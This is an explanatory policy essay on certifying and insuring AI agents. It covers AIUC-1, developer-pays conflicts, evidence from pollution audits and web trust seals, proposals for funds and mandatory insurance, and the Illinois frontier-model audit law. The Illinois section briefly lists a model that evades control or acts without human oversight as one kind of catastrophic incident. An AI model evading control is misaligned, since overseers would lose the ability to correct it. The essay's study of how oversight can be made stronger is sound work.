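AIUC is the trading name of Caliber Labs, PBC, a public benefit corporation founded in 2024, according to Preqin's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company*. A public benefit corporation can make profits but also commits to a stated public purpose. In July 2025 the company raised $15 million from investors led by Nat Friedman, the former chief executive of GitHub, as Goldman (2025) reported in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, also invested. AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, was an early Anthropic employee, and another founder, Rajiv Dattani, was formerly chief operating officer at METR.

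AIUC's plan combines standards, audits and insurance. AIUC tests an AI agent, and the results help set the price of a policy that pays if the agent causes harm. Kvist compares this to car insurance, where airbags can earn the driver a lower premium. AIUC has said its policies cover losses of up to $50 million, according to Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*.

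Mindgard, citing media reports, describes AIUC as an underwriting agent that designs policies, sets prices and signs up customers on behalf of a licensed insurer. The insurer, not AIUC, pays the claims. Mindgard names Beazley as one partner. AIUC keeps a commission on each premium and may receive an extra one if losses on the insurer's policies stay low.

Suppose a vendor pays a premium of $200,000, the commission is 15%, and the extra commission is 5% (all three figures are invented). AIUC earns $30,000 at once and $10,000 more if losses are low. The $30,000 is as much as Northgate charges for a first assessment. If the agent causes a $2 million loss, the insurer pays the $2 million and AIUC loses the $10,000. AIUC could lose more if the loss also costs it the extra commission on other policies, or if the insurer ends the partnership. AIUC therefore has a financial stake in how safe the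 agents are, but a much smaller one than the insurer.

The insurance business could improve the criteria over time, because AIUC would learn from each claim about a failure that the tests had missed. Kvist told Goldman that the company would track where agents go wrong. There can't be much claims history yet. Even if AIUC's partners had insured 20 agents for a year without a claim, the 95% upper bound on the yearly claim rate would be about 14%. Prices must therefore depend heavily on test results and judgment.

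ElevenLabs was the first company to buy a policy backed by AIUC-1, and it has also become a sales channel. It tells customers that agents built on its platform are "up to 75% of the way towards certification", and that one customer earned a certificate in four weeks for an agent that answers questions about property. If AIUC can reuse its work on the platform for every agent built there, each additional certificate should cost less to produce.

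The AICPA could open a much larger sales channel. On October 19, 2026, the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering that pairs a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes it as combining established assurance practice with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. The accountant examines the company's controls, and the AIUC-1 part shows how the agent behaves under attack. The offering is in a pilot phase, and a full launch is expected in early 2027, according to the *Journal of Accountancy*.

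Many software companies already pay an accounting firm for a SOC 2 report, so the firm could sell an AIUC-1 assessment as part of the same job. AIUC would reach those companies without having to find them one by one. Desai calls the offering promising but runs Schellman, which sells the work. Desai also warns that assurance could become too expensive for smaller developers. A $30,000 fee is 1% of revenue for a company with $3 million in sales and 10% for one with $300,000.

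### Why developers buy without a legal duty

The most direct reason to buy a certificate is that large companies' purchasing departments send software vendors long security questionnaires before signing a contract. Schellman reported in February 2025 that some industries were beginning to add questions based on ISO/IEC 42001, and that Microsoft was updating its supplier programme to include requirements for vendors that use AI. A vendor with a certificate can answer some of those questions by attaching it. If Harrow makes $50,000 a year from a typical large customer, a $30,000 certificate pays for itself if it wins one customer Harrow would otherwise have lost.

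*What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* also gives buyer requests as the clearest reason for a vendor to get the certificate. If no customer asks for it, a vendor like Harrow may do better to spend the money on another engineer.

Insurance gives vendors a second reason to get certified. GARP, an association of risk managers, reports that existing policies can leave substantial gaps for losses involving AI. For example, a company's cyber insurance may cover hacking but not losses caused by its own chatbot misquoting a price. An AIUC-1 certificate gives a vendor access to a policy written for AI agents, but it isn't the only route to coverage. Armilla AI sells liability insurance for companies that use AI, in addition to its warranties.

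The buyer's insurer may also add to demand for certification. Soupel (2026), in *How AI Risks Can Affect Accounting Firms’ E&O Insurance*, writes that commercial insurers increasingly consider how businesses use AI when they set premiums and terms. An accounting firm that expects its insurer to ask about AI has a reason to ask its software suppliers for evidence. It is less clear whether a certificate lowers premiums. Kvist said only that systems that pass "could" get better terms. A 10% discount would cover a $30,000 fee only for a company that pays at least $300,000 in premiums, so for a small vendor the discount alone is a poor reason to buy.

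A certificate may also help a vendor if a customer sues. The vendor can present the assessment as evidence that it took reasonable care, though a court may disagree. But the audit report could hurt the vendor if it lists a weakness that nobody fixed. Legal uncertainty also delays sales. Kvist told Goldman that GitHub's customers were wary of adopting its programming assistant, Copilot, partly because of the risk of intellectual property disputes.

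The reputational value of certification is easiest to see in companies' press releases. Fieldguide (2026) claims to be the first AI platform for audit and advisory work to earn AIUC-1 certification. KPMG (2026) claims to be the first Big Four accounting firm to earn it, and *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports BlackLine's claim to be the first "agentic financial operations platform" to do so. If most of a company's rivals also get certified, the certificate will be worth less as advertising, and vendors will renew mainly because customers would notice if they stopped.

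### How much demand is there?

By November 2026, at least nine AIUC-1 certificate holders had appeared in companies' announcements and registers: Ada, BlackLine, Cursor, ElevenLabs, Fieldguide, Fin, Harvey, KPMG and Lovable. The true number is probably higher, since some vendors don't publicise their certificates. If nine clients had each paid $50,000 (an invented price), AIUC would have received $450,000, or 3% of what it raised from investors in 2025. A young company can live on investment only for a while.

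Some of these buyers have other reasons to support the standard. KPMG paid to put its own agent through more than 900 technical tests, but in the same announcement AIUC's Dattani spoke of "opening the door to a broader assurance relationship" with the firm. KPMG may therefore hope to sell AIUC-1 work as well as buy it. More than 250 security leaders from large companies belong to the standard's consortium, which suggests that big buyers take the subject seriously. However, joining a consortium takes much less commitment than refusing to buy from uncertified vendors.

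The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, covers a much wider market. It counts more than 524 companies in the UK's AI assurance market, with a gross value added of about £1.01 billion in 2024. Gross value added is what companies produce minus the goods and services they use up, so it is smaller than their sales. The department thinks it could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if the country removes barriers to AI adoption, which would require growth of about 30% a year for 11 years.

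These numbers are a poor guide to demand for certificates. Assurance includes any way of measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an AI system is trustworthy, and the department notes that independent firms make up a relatively small part of the market. Goldman reports Kvist's even bolder forecast of a $500 billion market for insuring AI agents by 2030. Kvist sells that insurance, and even an accurate forecast of premiums wouldn't show how much vendors will pay for certification.

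### Why a certifier may reveal only a pass

A certifier also chooses how much to tell buyers, and this choice affects its income. Alessandro Lizzeri modeled the choice in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (1999). In the model, sellers know the quality of their goods, buyers don't, and a single certifier can find it out. The certifier announces its fee and what it will publish before sellers decide whether to pay.

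Suppose AI agents have already been built and their values to buyers are spread evenly from nothing to $100,000. If the certifier publishes each agent's exact value, owners of poor agents won't pay for certification. The most profitable fee is $25,000, which only owners of the more valuable half of agents will pay. The uncertified agents are then worth $25,000 on average, so buyers will pay $25,000 for one. The owner of a $60,000 agent therefore keeps $35,000 with a certificate and would get $25,000 without one. The certifier earns an average of $12,500 per agent on the market, certified or not.

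Now suppose the certifier gives the same certificate to everyone who pays. Buyers will pay the average value, $50,000, for a certified agent. If they also assume that an agent without a certificate is worthless, every seller will pay up to $50,000 to have one. The certifier earns four times as much, and buyers learn nothing. If some products are so bad that nobody should sell them, Lizzeri's certifier sets a minimum standard but reveals nothing about the differences between products that pass.

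Unlike in the model, buyers in the AI market can't assume that every uncertified agent is worthless, because most agents have no certificate in 2026. Vendors can also improve a weak agent before a retest, whereas quality in the model is fixed. But the certifier's position is fairly similar to the one in the model. In mid-2026 Mindgard described AIUC-1 as the only published standard designed for AI agents with independent certification and adversarial testing built in. The public sees only that an agent passed, and the vendor controls the report with the details.

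Lizzeri also finds that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything. Mindgard expects rival standards for agents, perhaps from NIST or ISO. Until they arrive, AIUC's insurance business is the most likely source of finer distinctions, because an insurer pricing a policy needs to know how risky the agent is, not just whether it passed. A buyer could ask two certified vendors what each pays per million dollars of cover, although premiums would also depend on what the agents do and how many people use them.

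## Can a certificate be trusted when the certified company pays for it?

Harrow pays Northgate for the first assessment and every renewal, and it can switch to another certifier. The shops that rely on the certificate pay Northgate nothing. When the company under assessment chooses and pays its assessor, the arrangement is called the developer-pays model. Northgate still counts as a third party because Harrow doesn't control it, but Northgate wants to keep Harrow's business.

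### How the fee can affect the result

A vendor that fears a strict assessor can look for a lenient one. Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, compares this with the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Securities issuers shopped around for favorable ratings, which put pressure on competing agencies to be generous. Weil, a law professor, expects private bodies that certify AI developers to face the same pressure if developers can choose among them.

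A vendor can get an unsafe agent certified by shopping among certifiers, even if none of them is corrupt. Suppose three certifiers are honest but fallible, and an unsafe agent has a one-in-five chance of passing with each. If their mistakes are independent, a vendor that tries all three has a 49% chance of at least one pass. Certifiers keep refusals confidential, so buyers see only the pass.

Refusing an existing client would also cost Northgate the expected $100,000 in renewal fees, about $40,000 of which would be profit. The pressure probably affects outright refusals less than small decisions, where a certifier can choose the more lenient option every time without lying. For example, Northgate's auditors had to decide whether the split refunds were a major or a minor nonconformity, and its testers had to decide whether to make 600 or 60 new attempts on the corrected version.

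A client can also steer the assessor away from the weak parts of a product. Desai, Schellman's chief executive, describes an evaluator that agrees to a narrow scope and issues a favourable report, which customers may mistake for an endorsement of the whole system. Requiring audits by law doesn't prevent narrow scopes. A 2021 New York City law requires audits of AI hiring tools, but its scope seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much, according to the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026).

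Desai also questions the objectivity of firms that help design the safeguards they later assess. Such a firm would have to criticise its own work and may hope for more consulting fees. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) recall that Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions from the company in consulting fees and ignored signs of fraud.

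Individual assessors can have conflicts even if their employer has none. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticises AEF-1, a set of conditions from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that evaluate AI. AEF-1's employment question covers whether evaluation staff currently work for the developer or its direct competitors, but not past jobs or job offers. In METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, the answer was "No" even though one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic. Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures for this, so METR seems to have told readers more than the question required. Scientific journals routinely require broader disclosure. *PNAS*, for example, treats competing interests as relevant if they occurred in the 48 months before submission.

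### Does reputation keep certifiers honest?

The usual reply is that if Northgate passes bad agents, buyers will stop trusting its certificate and vendors will stop paying for it. Supporters of private verification add that the present situation is worse than paid certification. Gillian Hadfield, who proposed that governments license competing private regulators, and Freedman argue in Fortune (2026) that outsiders have no independent way to tell a frontier company with excellent safety practices from a mediocre one.

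Reputation deters lenient certification if a bad certificate costs the certifier more, on average, than it brings in. Suppose a public scandal would cost Northgate $2 million in lost profit, and keeping a doubtful client is worth $40,000. Leniency is then profitable whenever the chance of a scandal is below 2%. An unsafe agent may well cause harm more often than that, but for a scandal to follow, somebody must also notice the harm, trace it to a weakness that existed during the tests, look up who certified the agent and persuade other buyers that the certifier should have caught the weakness. If the agent has a 20% chance of a serious failure and each of those four steps happens half the time, the chance of a scandal is only 1.25%.

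These numbers are invented, but they illustrate where reputation is weakest. Reputation does little where failures are hard to see, which is the defining problem of a credence good. It also does less when a certifier is new and has less business to lose, or when it depends on a few large clients.

Studies of credit rating agencies, which also had reputations to protect, point the same way. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites two of them. The first compared the ratings that two agencies gave the same companies, where the rated companies paid one agency and investors paid the other. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. In the second, a rating agency's internal surveillance team judged complex securities more accurately than its business-oriented ratings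 team, and the gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades.

Underwriters Laboratories is the usual counterexample. Manufacturers pay for its tests, and people trust its mark on billions of products. Weil argues that this works because the people who buy a product are usually the ones it could hurt, so they insist on serious testing. Harrow's agent only partly fits this pattern. A shop loses money if the agent pays false refunds, but its customers suffer if the agent leaks their addresses. With a frontier model, much of the risk falls on strangers, such as a company that a rogue model attacks. Reputation is therefore likely to protect buyers from bad refunds better than it protects the public from a catastrophe.

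### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Duflo and colleagues studied the payment problem in a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential for pollution have been legally required to submit a yearly environmental audit. These audits don't lead to a certificate, but each plant chooses and pays its auditor, as Harrow does.

Auditors often did not take all the required samples, although the system's rules looked strict. Audit teams had to renew their approval every two years, an audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and an auditor that filed inaccurate reports could lose its approval. But plants that reported a payment paid only about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the trial, cost about 40,000.

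The trial covered 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly put 233 of them under a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors, at a flat 45,000 rupees per audit in the first year.
- Independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
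- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half received 52,500.

The other 240 plants kept the old system. Near the end of the trial, the colleges repeated readings at some of those plants too, which let the researchers compare auditors' honesty under the two systems.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that pollution was within the legal limit, often by a small margin that would attract little attention. Under the new one, false passes were 23 percentage points less common, a fall of about 80%. Plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants cut it most. Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year, and these firms reported more accurately under the new one, so the false passes weren't due only to the old system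 attracting dishonest auditors.

The trial tested the four changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed, although Duflo and colleagues have non-experimental evidence that accuracy pay helped. They expect the changes to depend on one another. Auditors who were paid more but not re-checked could still take bribes. Even with re-checks, if plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency could help an auditor get hired again.

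The trial tests how auditors behave when the terms of their work change. It does not test whether certificates identify safer companies or make companies safer. The findings on auditor behavior should apply fairly well to AI certification, because Northgate has the same reason to please its client. The size of the effect may differ, since there are few markets where auditors skip the measurements to begin with.

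Pollution is also easier to re-measure than most of what an AI certifier assesses. Another team could rerun Northgate's attacks on a saved copy of version 4.3, but two competent, honest auditors might disagree about whether Harrow's plan for mistaken refunds is good enough. The dirtiest plants had a strong reason to clean up because the regulator could have their electricity cut off, whereas a vendor with a voluntary certificate risks only losing the certificate.

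### Website seals

Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, studied certificates that companies chose to buy. TRUSTe sold privacy seals to websites for up to $7,999 a year. Edelman assessed how the sites behaved using data from SiteAdvisor. SiteAdvisor's software gave each site a new email address to see how much junk mail arrived, and it installed the site's downloads on virtual computers to look for spyware.

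| Sites | Number in the sample | Untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's tests |
|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe seal | 924 | 5.4% |
| No TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 1.0% |

TRUSTe's certified sites were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as the rest. The gap remained when Edelman controlled for traffic and type of site, and when the comparison covered only sites with downloads or sign-up forms. Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, but the automated tests left little room for favouritism towards particular sites.

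This is evidence of selection. TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' self-assessments, so a bad site could get the same seal as a good one and had more to gain from it. Edelman's data can't show whether certification changed anyone's behaviour. TRUSTe (2006) disputed the finding, which was already circulating, replying that 12% of applicants never earned the seal and that every certified site had to make changes first. Both accounts could be true, because a site can improve its privacy policy and still be worse than average. TRUSTe's criteria also didn't cover spyware, so some of the 50 untrustworthy sites may have met every requirement. Visitors who took the seal to mean that such a site was safe would still have been misled.

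The other seal in the table came from the Better Business Bureau, which evaluated applicants in more detail. Only three of its 287 sites failed, too few for the difference from uncertified sites to be statistically significant. The Bureau issued only 631 certificates, built up a backlog and closed the seal to new applicants, whereas defenders of the reputation argument would expect its seal to have won customers from TRUSTe. TRUSTe had more than 1,500 certified sites in January 2006 and had revoked two certificates in ten years. Of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003, it found none that required a member to change anything.

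Edelman suggests that a weak seal can survive if some users are naive or learn slowly, because later members benefit from the reputation of early ones. TRUSTe started with reputable companies. None of the 28 sites that held its seal in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of those that held it in January 2006. Edelman had to judge the earlier sites by their later behaviour, so the trend is approximate. AIUC-1's early customers also include well-known companies, but we can infer little from their quality about who will hold the certificate in five years.

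Buyers of AI have some advantages over people browsing the web. A shop can ask Harrow for the audit report, and schemes such as AIUC-1 include technical tests. But a purchasing department that only needs a document for its files has no reason to care how strict the certifier was. If many buyers are like that, weak certificates can stay on the market even though nobody trusts them.

### Hospitals and workplaces

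Lam and colleagues, writing in the *BMJ* in 2018, compared accredited American hospitals with hospitals that state inspectors reviewed instead, and found little or no difference in patients' death rates. Because hospitals choose which kind of review they have, the study can't separate the effect of accreditation from differences between the hospitals that choose it. It also doesn't show that outside checks are useless, since both groups had them. For AI, the finding is a reason not to assume that a private certifier will do better than a competent public inspector.

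Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel studied workplaces with certified safety management systems, which are similar to the AI management systems certified under ISO/IEC 42001. They found that safer workplaces were more likely to get certified and that injuries fell further after certification, which suggests that certification itself helped. This is the most encouraging result for AI management-system certificates. But employers count injuries in a fairly standard way, and companies with certified AI management systems have no comparable number to reduce.

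### HITRUST's breach figures

HITRUST advertises a 99.62% "breach-free rate" among the environments it certifies, under the heading "The Only Certification Proven to Work". The figure, which isn't specific to AI systems, means that about one in 263 certified environments had a breach. HITRUST doesn't say on its product page how many environments it counted, over what period, or what it counted as a breach.

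Above all, the figure needs a comparison group of uncertified environments of similar size, in the same industries and with similar data, over the same period. Both groups would need the same definition of a breach and an equal chance of detecting one. If 0.4% of the uncertified environments had a breach, certification would have made no visible difference. If 4% did, the certificate would at least be a sign of a safer company. The certificate still might not be the cause, because a hospital with a large security team is more likely both to apply for one and to keep intruders out.

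HITRUST could better test whether certification reduces breaches by comparing applicants that barely passed with those that barely failed, or by following the same companies before and after certification. Either study would have to be large, because breaches are rare. Researchers would need about 6,000 environments in each group to reliably distinguish a breach rate of 0.38% from one twice as high.

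The rate also depends on what HITRUST counts. HITRUST can revoke its AI certificate after an intrusion. If it revoked certificates after breaches and then counted only valid ones, the rate would be close to 100% even if the certificate was worth little. Breaches in parts of a company outside the certified environment may not count either. Until HITRUST compares its rate with that of a suitable group, the 99.62% is not evidence that certified companies were already more secure or that certification made them so.

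### Rules and penalties for certifiers

The oldest remedy is accreditation, and an accreditation body can catch a certifier whose auditors lack training or whose files have gaps. It is worse at catching leniency, because it has to decide whether an auditor's judgment was too generous. Certifiers also pay for their own accreditation, so accreditation bodies have the same conflict of interest as certifiers. Gujarat's auditors had official approval and could lose it, yet their reports were unreliable because hardly anyone checked them.

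Partnership on AI, a non-profit, recommends that professional associations for AI assessors vet applicants, investigate complaints and expel members. Weil doubts that governments can police private verifiers well, because a public body able to check their technical judgments would need so much expertise that there would be less reason to outsource the work. This overstates the problem, since reviewing a sample of assessments takes fewer experts than doing them all, although someone still has to hire those experts.

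Desai complains that the White House accord AI companies signed in September 2026 calls for outside assessments without defining who may do them, what independence requires or how assessors should handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of commercial ties before work begins and independent review of the assessments' quality. Schellman sells accredited AI assessments, so strict entry rules would help it against unaccredited rivals. That is a reason to be careful about who writes the qualifications, but the missing definitions are a problem for everyone else too.

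Bans on consulting, such as the one in ISO/IEC 17021-1, cost little and remove an obvious conflict of interest. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) applies a similar idea to outside evaluators who work inside frontier companies. Under its conditions, the company shouldn't own or govern the evaluator's organisation or have other significant business with it, and the organisation's pay shouldn't depend on its findings. More than 200 researchers and evaluators signed the letter (Johnson, 2026, *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*). Such rules don't solve the renewal problem, because Northgate's future fees depend on its findings in practice even though no contract ties them together.

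Rules on who owns an assessor should also cover stakes held by the developer's rivals. OpenAI named Goodfire as an embedded assessor in November 2026, and Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. Bak-Coleman points out that if Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but wouldn't bar Goodfire from assessing OpenAI. It isn't clear from the public announcements whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. American heart specialists have a stricter rule for the panels that write their treatment guidelines, where a member with ties to a competing manufacturer may discuss the recommendations concerned but can't vote on them. A certification scheme could apply the same rule to whoever makes the final decision.

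Re-checks address leniency more directly. Suppose a scheme owner has a second team repeat one in five assessments, chosen at random. If a certifier wrongly passes five clients, there is a 67% chance that the second team will re-check at least one of them. If each re-check costs $15,000, half the price of a first assessment in the Northgate example, re-checking adds $3,000 to the average certificate. The vendor would have to keep a copy of the tested version, because otherwise the certifier could blame any difference on an update. The second team must also not depend on the certifier for work. In the Gujarat trial, the re-checkers were colleges that could never audit the plants. Regulators could also make certifiers publish the complaints they receive about certified companies, a cheaper measure that Edelman suggests.

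Liability would make the certifier pay for some of its mistakes. TRUSTe's terms forbade users to rely on its certificates, and its rival disclaimed liability too. Edelman proposes that certifiers should face negligence claims when they fall short of a reasonable standard of care, at least for their worst errors. Suppose an unsafe agent has a 10% chance of causing a $2 million loss, and a court would make Northgate cover the loss half the time. Passing the agent then costs Northgate $100,000 on average, more than the $40,000 it gains by keeping the client.

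But a certifier can avoid liability by refusing difficult products, and a small one can't pay large claims. Northgate, for example, earns $640,000 in a good year. Edelman notes that similar claims against auditors and rating agencies have had mixed results. Regulators can also act, but slowly. In 2014, eight years after dismissing Edelman's findings, TRUSTe settled federal charges that it had deceived consumers through its seal programme.

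### Changing who chooses and pays

The measures above all leave Harrow free to choose its certifier, but three proposals for AI would take that choice away from the developer. Koivula and Tlaie want leading AI companies to pay into a common fund. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) calls for a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors and assign them to developers. Weil would require developers to carry liability insurance. The first two would pay for audits or evaluations. None of the three is a certification scheme, but certifiers could work under similar terms.

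| Arrangement | Who chooses the assessor | Source of the money | Likely cost to a lenient assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer-pays certification | The developer | The developer | Possible loss of reputation or accreditation |
| Gujarat trial | The researchers, at random | A central pool | Lower pay after re-checks |
| Assessment fund, Koivula and Tlaie | The fund | AI companies and donors | No more work from the fund |
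| Clearinghouse, Federation of American Scientists | The clearinghouse | Opt-in industry fees | Loss of accreditation |
| Mandatory insurance, Weil | The insurer | The developer's premiums | Loss of a client that has had to pay claims |

Under Koivula and Tlaie's plan, each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10–50 million, to a fund run by an independent non-profit. Audits at the second of the four levels that Brundage and colleagues propose cost $1 million or more each, so one contribution would pay for several. The non-profit would replace a company's assessors after a set period, and assessors would have a protected way to report interference. The formula would raise very little from a small vendor like Harrow, which has hardly any capital spending, so a product scheme would need a flat fee for each assessment instead.

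The Federation of American Scientists wants direct government oversight of the audit firms as well as neutral assignment. The plan's fees are opt-in, which should make it easier to start. But a developer with something to hide could stay out and keep hiring its own assessors, unless large customers or the government treated that as a warning sign.

Assigning auditors to companies also has drawbacks. The assigned auditor may know little about the product, and an auditor who leaves after a few years takes useful knowledge with them. Random assignment works best with many interchangeable auditors, as in Gujarat, where 42 firms worked in the trial's first year. Far fewer organisations can test a frontier model for dangerous abilities. If the pool held only three, a developer would soon be assigned the same ones again, and their staff might still hope for jobs with the developer.

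An assessor with no ties to the developer can also thoroughly assess the wrong things. The Center for Democracy & Technology warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could miss the main sources of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. Pooled funding won't prevent this if the companies that contribute also shape the criteria.

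### Mandatory insurance

Weil's proposal relies on insurers having their own money at stake. An insurer that underestimates a developer's risk pays more in claims than it planned for, and one that overestimates the risk loses the client, so insurers have a financial reason to assess accurately, whether they do the work themselves or hire a specialist. They can also keep monitoring the developer and make continued cover conditional on it fixing problems. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers can pay claims, neither of which requires it to judge AI models. Weil's precedent is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which is funded by car insurers and rates how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians.

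A blog post from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) gives another reason to involve insurers. A homeowner who makes a house fire-resistant also protects the neighbours, but gets no reward for protecting them. An insurer that covers most of the neighbourhood gains from every fire that doesn't spread, so it has more reason to invest in prevention. An insurer that covered several AI developers might similarly pay for safety research that no single developer would fund.

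But the incentive is only as large as the insurer's possible loss. Suppose an insurer has $1 billion to pay claims. An AI system with a 2% yearly chance of causing $50 million of damage costs the insurer an average of $1 million a year. A system with a 0.1% yearly chance of causing $100 billion of damage also costs the insurer $1 million a year, because the insurer goes bankrupt after paying the first billion. The second system causes an average of $100 million of damage a year, a hundred times as much as the first, but the two would get similar premiums.

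Weil accepts this limit and wants public oversight of the extreme risks that premiums don't cover. Weil also suggests that courts award punitive damages for near misses, and that all frontier developers share the cost of a catastrophe that any of them causes, as American nuclear operators do after a reactor accident. Some precautions, such as tighter security against model theft, reduce both ordinary and extreme losses, but an insurer would have little reason to pay for any that reduce only extreme ones.

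It is also unclear how well insurers can judge AI today. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* explains that insurers can't see which models their customers run or whether the safeguards they claim to have exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and insurers still never developed a way to verify customers' security, so they could price risk but do little to reduce it. Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* similarly says that insurers can't reward good behaviour in frontier AI if they can't model the risk. Some insurers would rather avoid the risk, and AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*.

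Weil replies that insurers covered satellites and nuclear reactors before either had a history of losses, and that they can charge more when a risk is unclear. That answers the worry about price, but the verification is still missing, and an insurer that can't tell a safe developer from an unsafe one will charge both the same high premium. Mandatory insurance would therefore still need competent assessors, but they would work for the insurer, which loses money when they are wrong.

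*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes a mutual insurer owned by the frontier developers. It would enforce standards, review incidents and pool safety research. The owners understand the technology better than any outside insurer, and each would lose money if the others were careless. But they would be judging themselves as a group, and might all prefer low standards because high ones are expensive. Dattani co-founded AIUC, which earns money from AI insurance.

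### What a voluntary scheme could do now

A certification scheme could adopt most of the Gujarat package without waiting for a law. Harrow would pay a flat fee to the scheme owner, which would pick a qualified certifier at random and pay that certifier regardless of the result. A separate team would re-check one assessment in five, and certifiers whose results the re-checks confirmed would earn more. The fee would have to cover the cost of real tests, since prices too low to cover the work were an early sign of trouble in Gujarat.

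The scheme owner would still earn more if more companies applied, so somebody outside it should choose the sample for re-checks and publish the results. Vendors might also prefer a rival scheme that lets them choose their certifier. The stricter scheme would survive only if enough large buyers, or their insurers, refused to accept the rival's certificate. Until then, a shop can ask Harrow who chose Northgate, whether another certifier turned the agent down first, and whether anyone has repeated the tests.

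## What do laws and government agreements require today?

Neither Illinois nor California requires an AI developer to hold a safety certificate. From 2028, Illinois will require the largest frontier developers to undergo a yearly audit. California will regulate the people who sell certain AI audits, but it doesn't require anyone to buy one. Six companies have promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors, but they face no penalty if they don't. The EU AI Act goes furthest. It requires a certificate for some high-risk systems, but lets providers assess many others themselves.

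### Illinois requires an audit

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers, though New York City already required audits of AI hiring tools. The Illinois requirement is in the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. The bill had passed the Illinois House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). California and New York have similar laws on frontier models, but Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) finds no audit requirement in either.

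The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits only of developers that exceed two thresholds. A developer must have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and it and its affiliates must have had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Later training counts towards the computing threshold, so a developer that uses 6 × 10^25 operations to train a model and another 5 × 10^25 to refine it exceeds it.

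The threshold is based on computing power rather than ability, so a developer that builds an equally dangerous model with less computing power does not need an audit. Harrow is also exempt, because it rents its model and earns far less than $500 million. If the company that makes Tern 2 is large enough, the auditor will examine that company, not Harrow's refund agent.

The auditor has to determine whether the developer complied with Section 10 of the Act. That section requires the developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition covers only incidents involving a model that helps make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. The framework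 must cover ten subjects, including how the developer detects dangerous abilities, protects unreleased model weights and manages models it uses only internally. The developer also has to follow the framework, publish a report with each new model and avoid materially false statements about its risks.

The text of the Illinois Act limits the audit to compliance with Section 10, although Latham & Watkins and Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe it as covering the whole Act. The duties to report safety incidents within 72 hours and to protect whistleblowers are in other sections. An auditor will still have reason to look at incidents, because the framework has to explain how the developer responds to them.

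Section 10 mostly lets developers choose their own safety rules. Suppose one developer's framework rules out releasing any model that gives a novice substantial help with a biological weapon, while another developer commits only to "consider appropriate safeguards". If both release a model after the same worrying test result, an auditor may report a material deviation at the first company and none at the second. A favorable audit report is therefore evidence that a developer kept its promises, which may be weak.

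### Who may audit, and what they can see

The developer chooses and pays the auditor, and no state body has to approve the choice. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must be competent, which includes having employed or contracted with people who understand the safety of frontier models.

*Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* quotes Daniel Didech, the bill's House sponsor, who was comfortable with the audit requirement because he thought small specialist firms and large accounting firms could already do the work. Latham & Watkins expect a shortage of qualified auditors, at least at first, because financial auditors may know too little about AI safety and AI researchers may have no experience of formal audits. A shortage seems more likely, because the Act calls for audits "consistent with generally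 accepted auditing standards", but such standards were written for company accounts, and in September 2026 there was still no agreed standard for a rigorous frontier AI audit.

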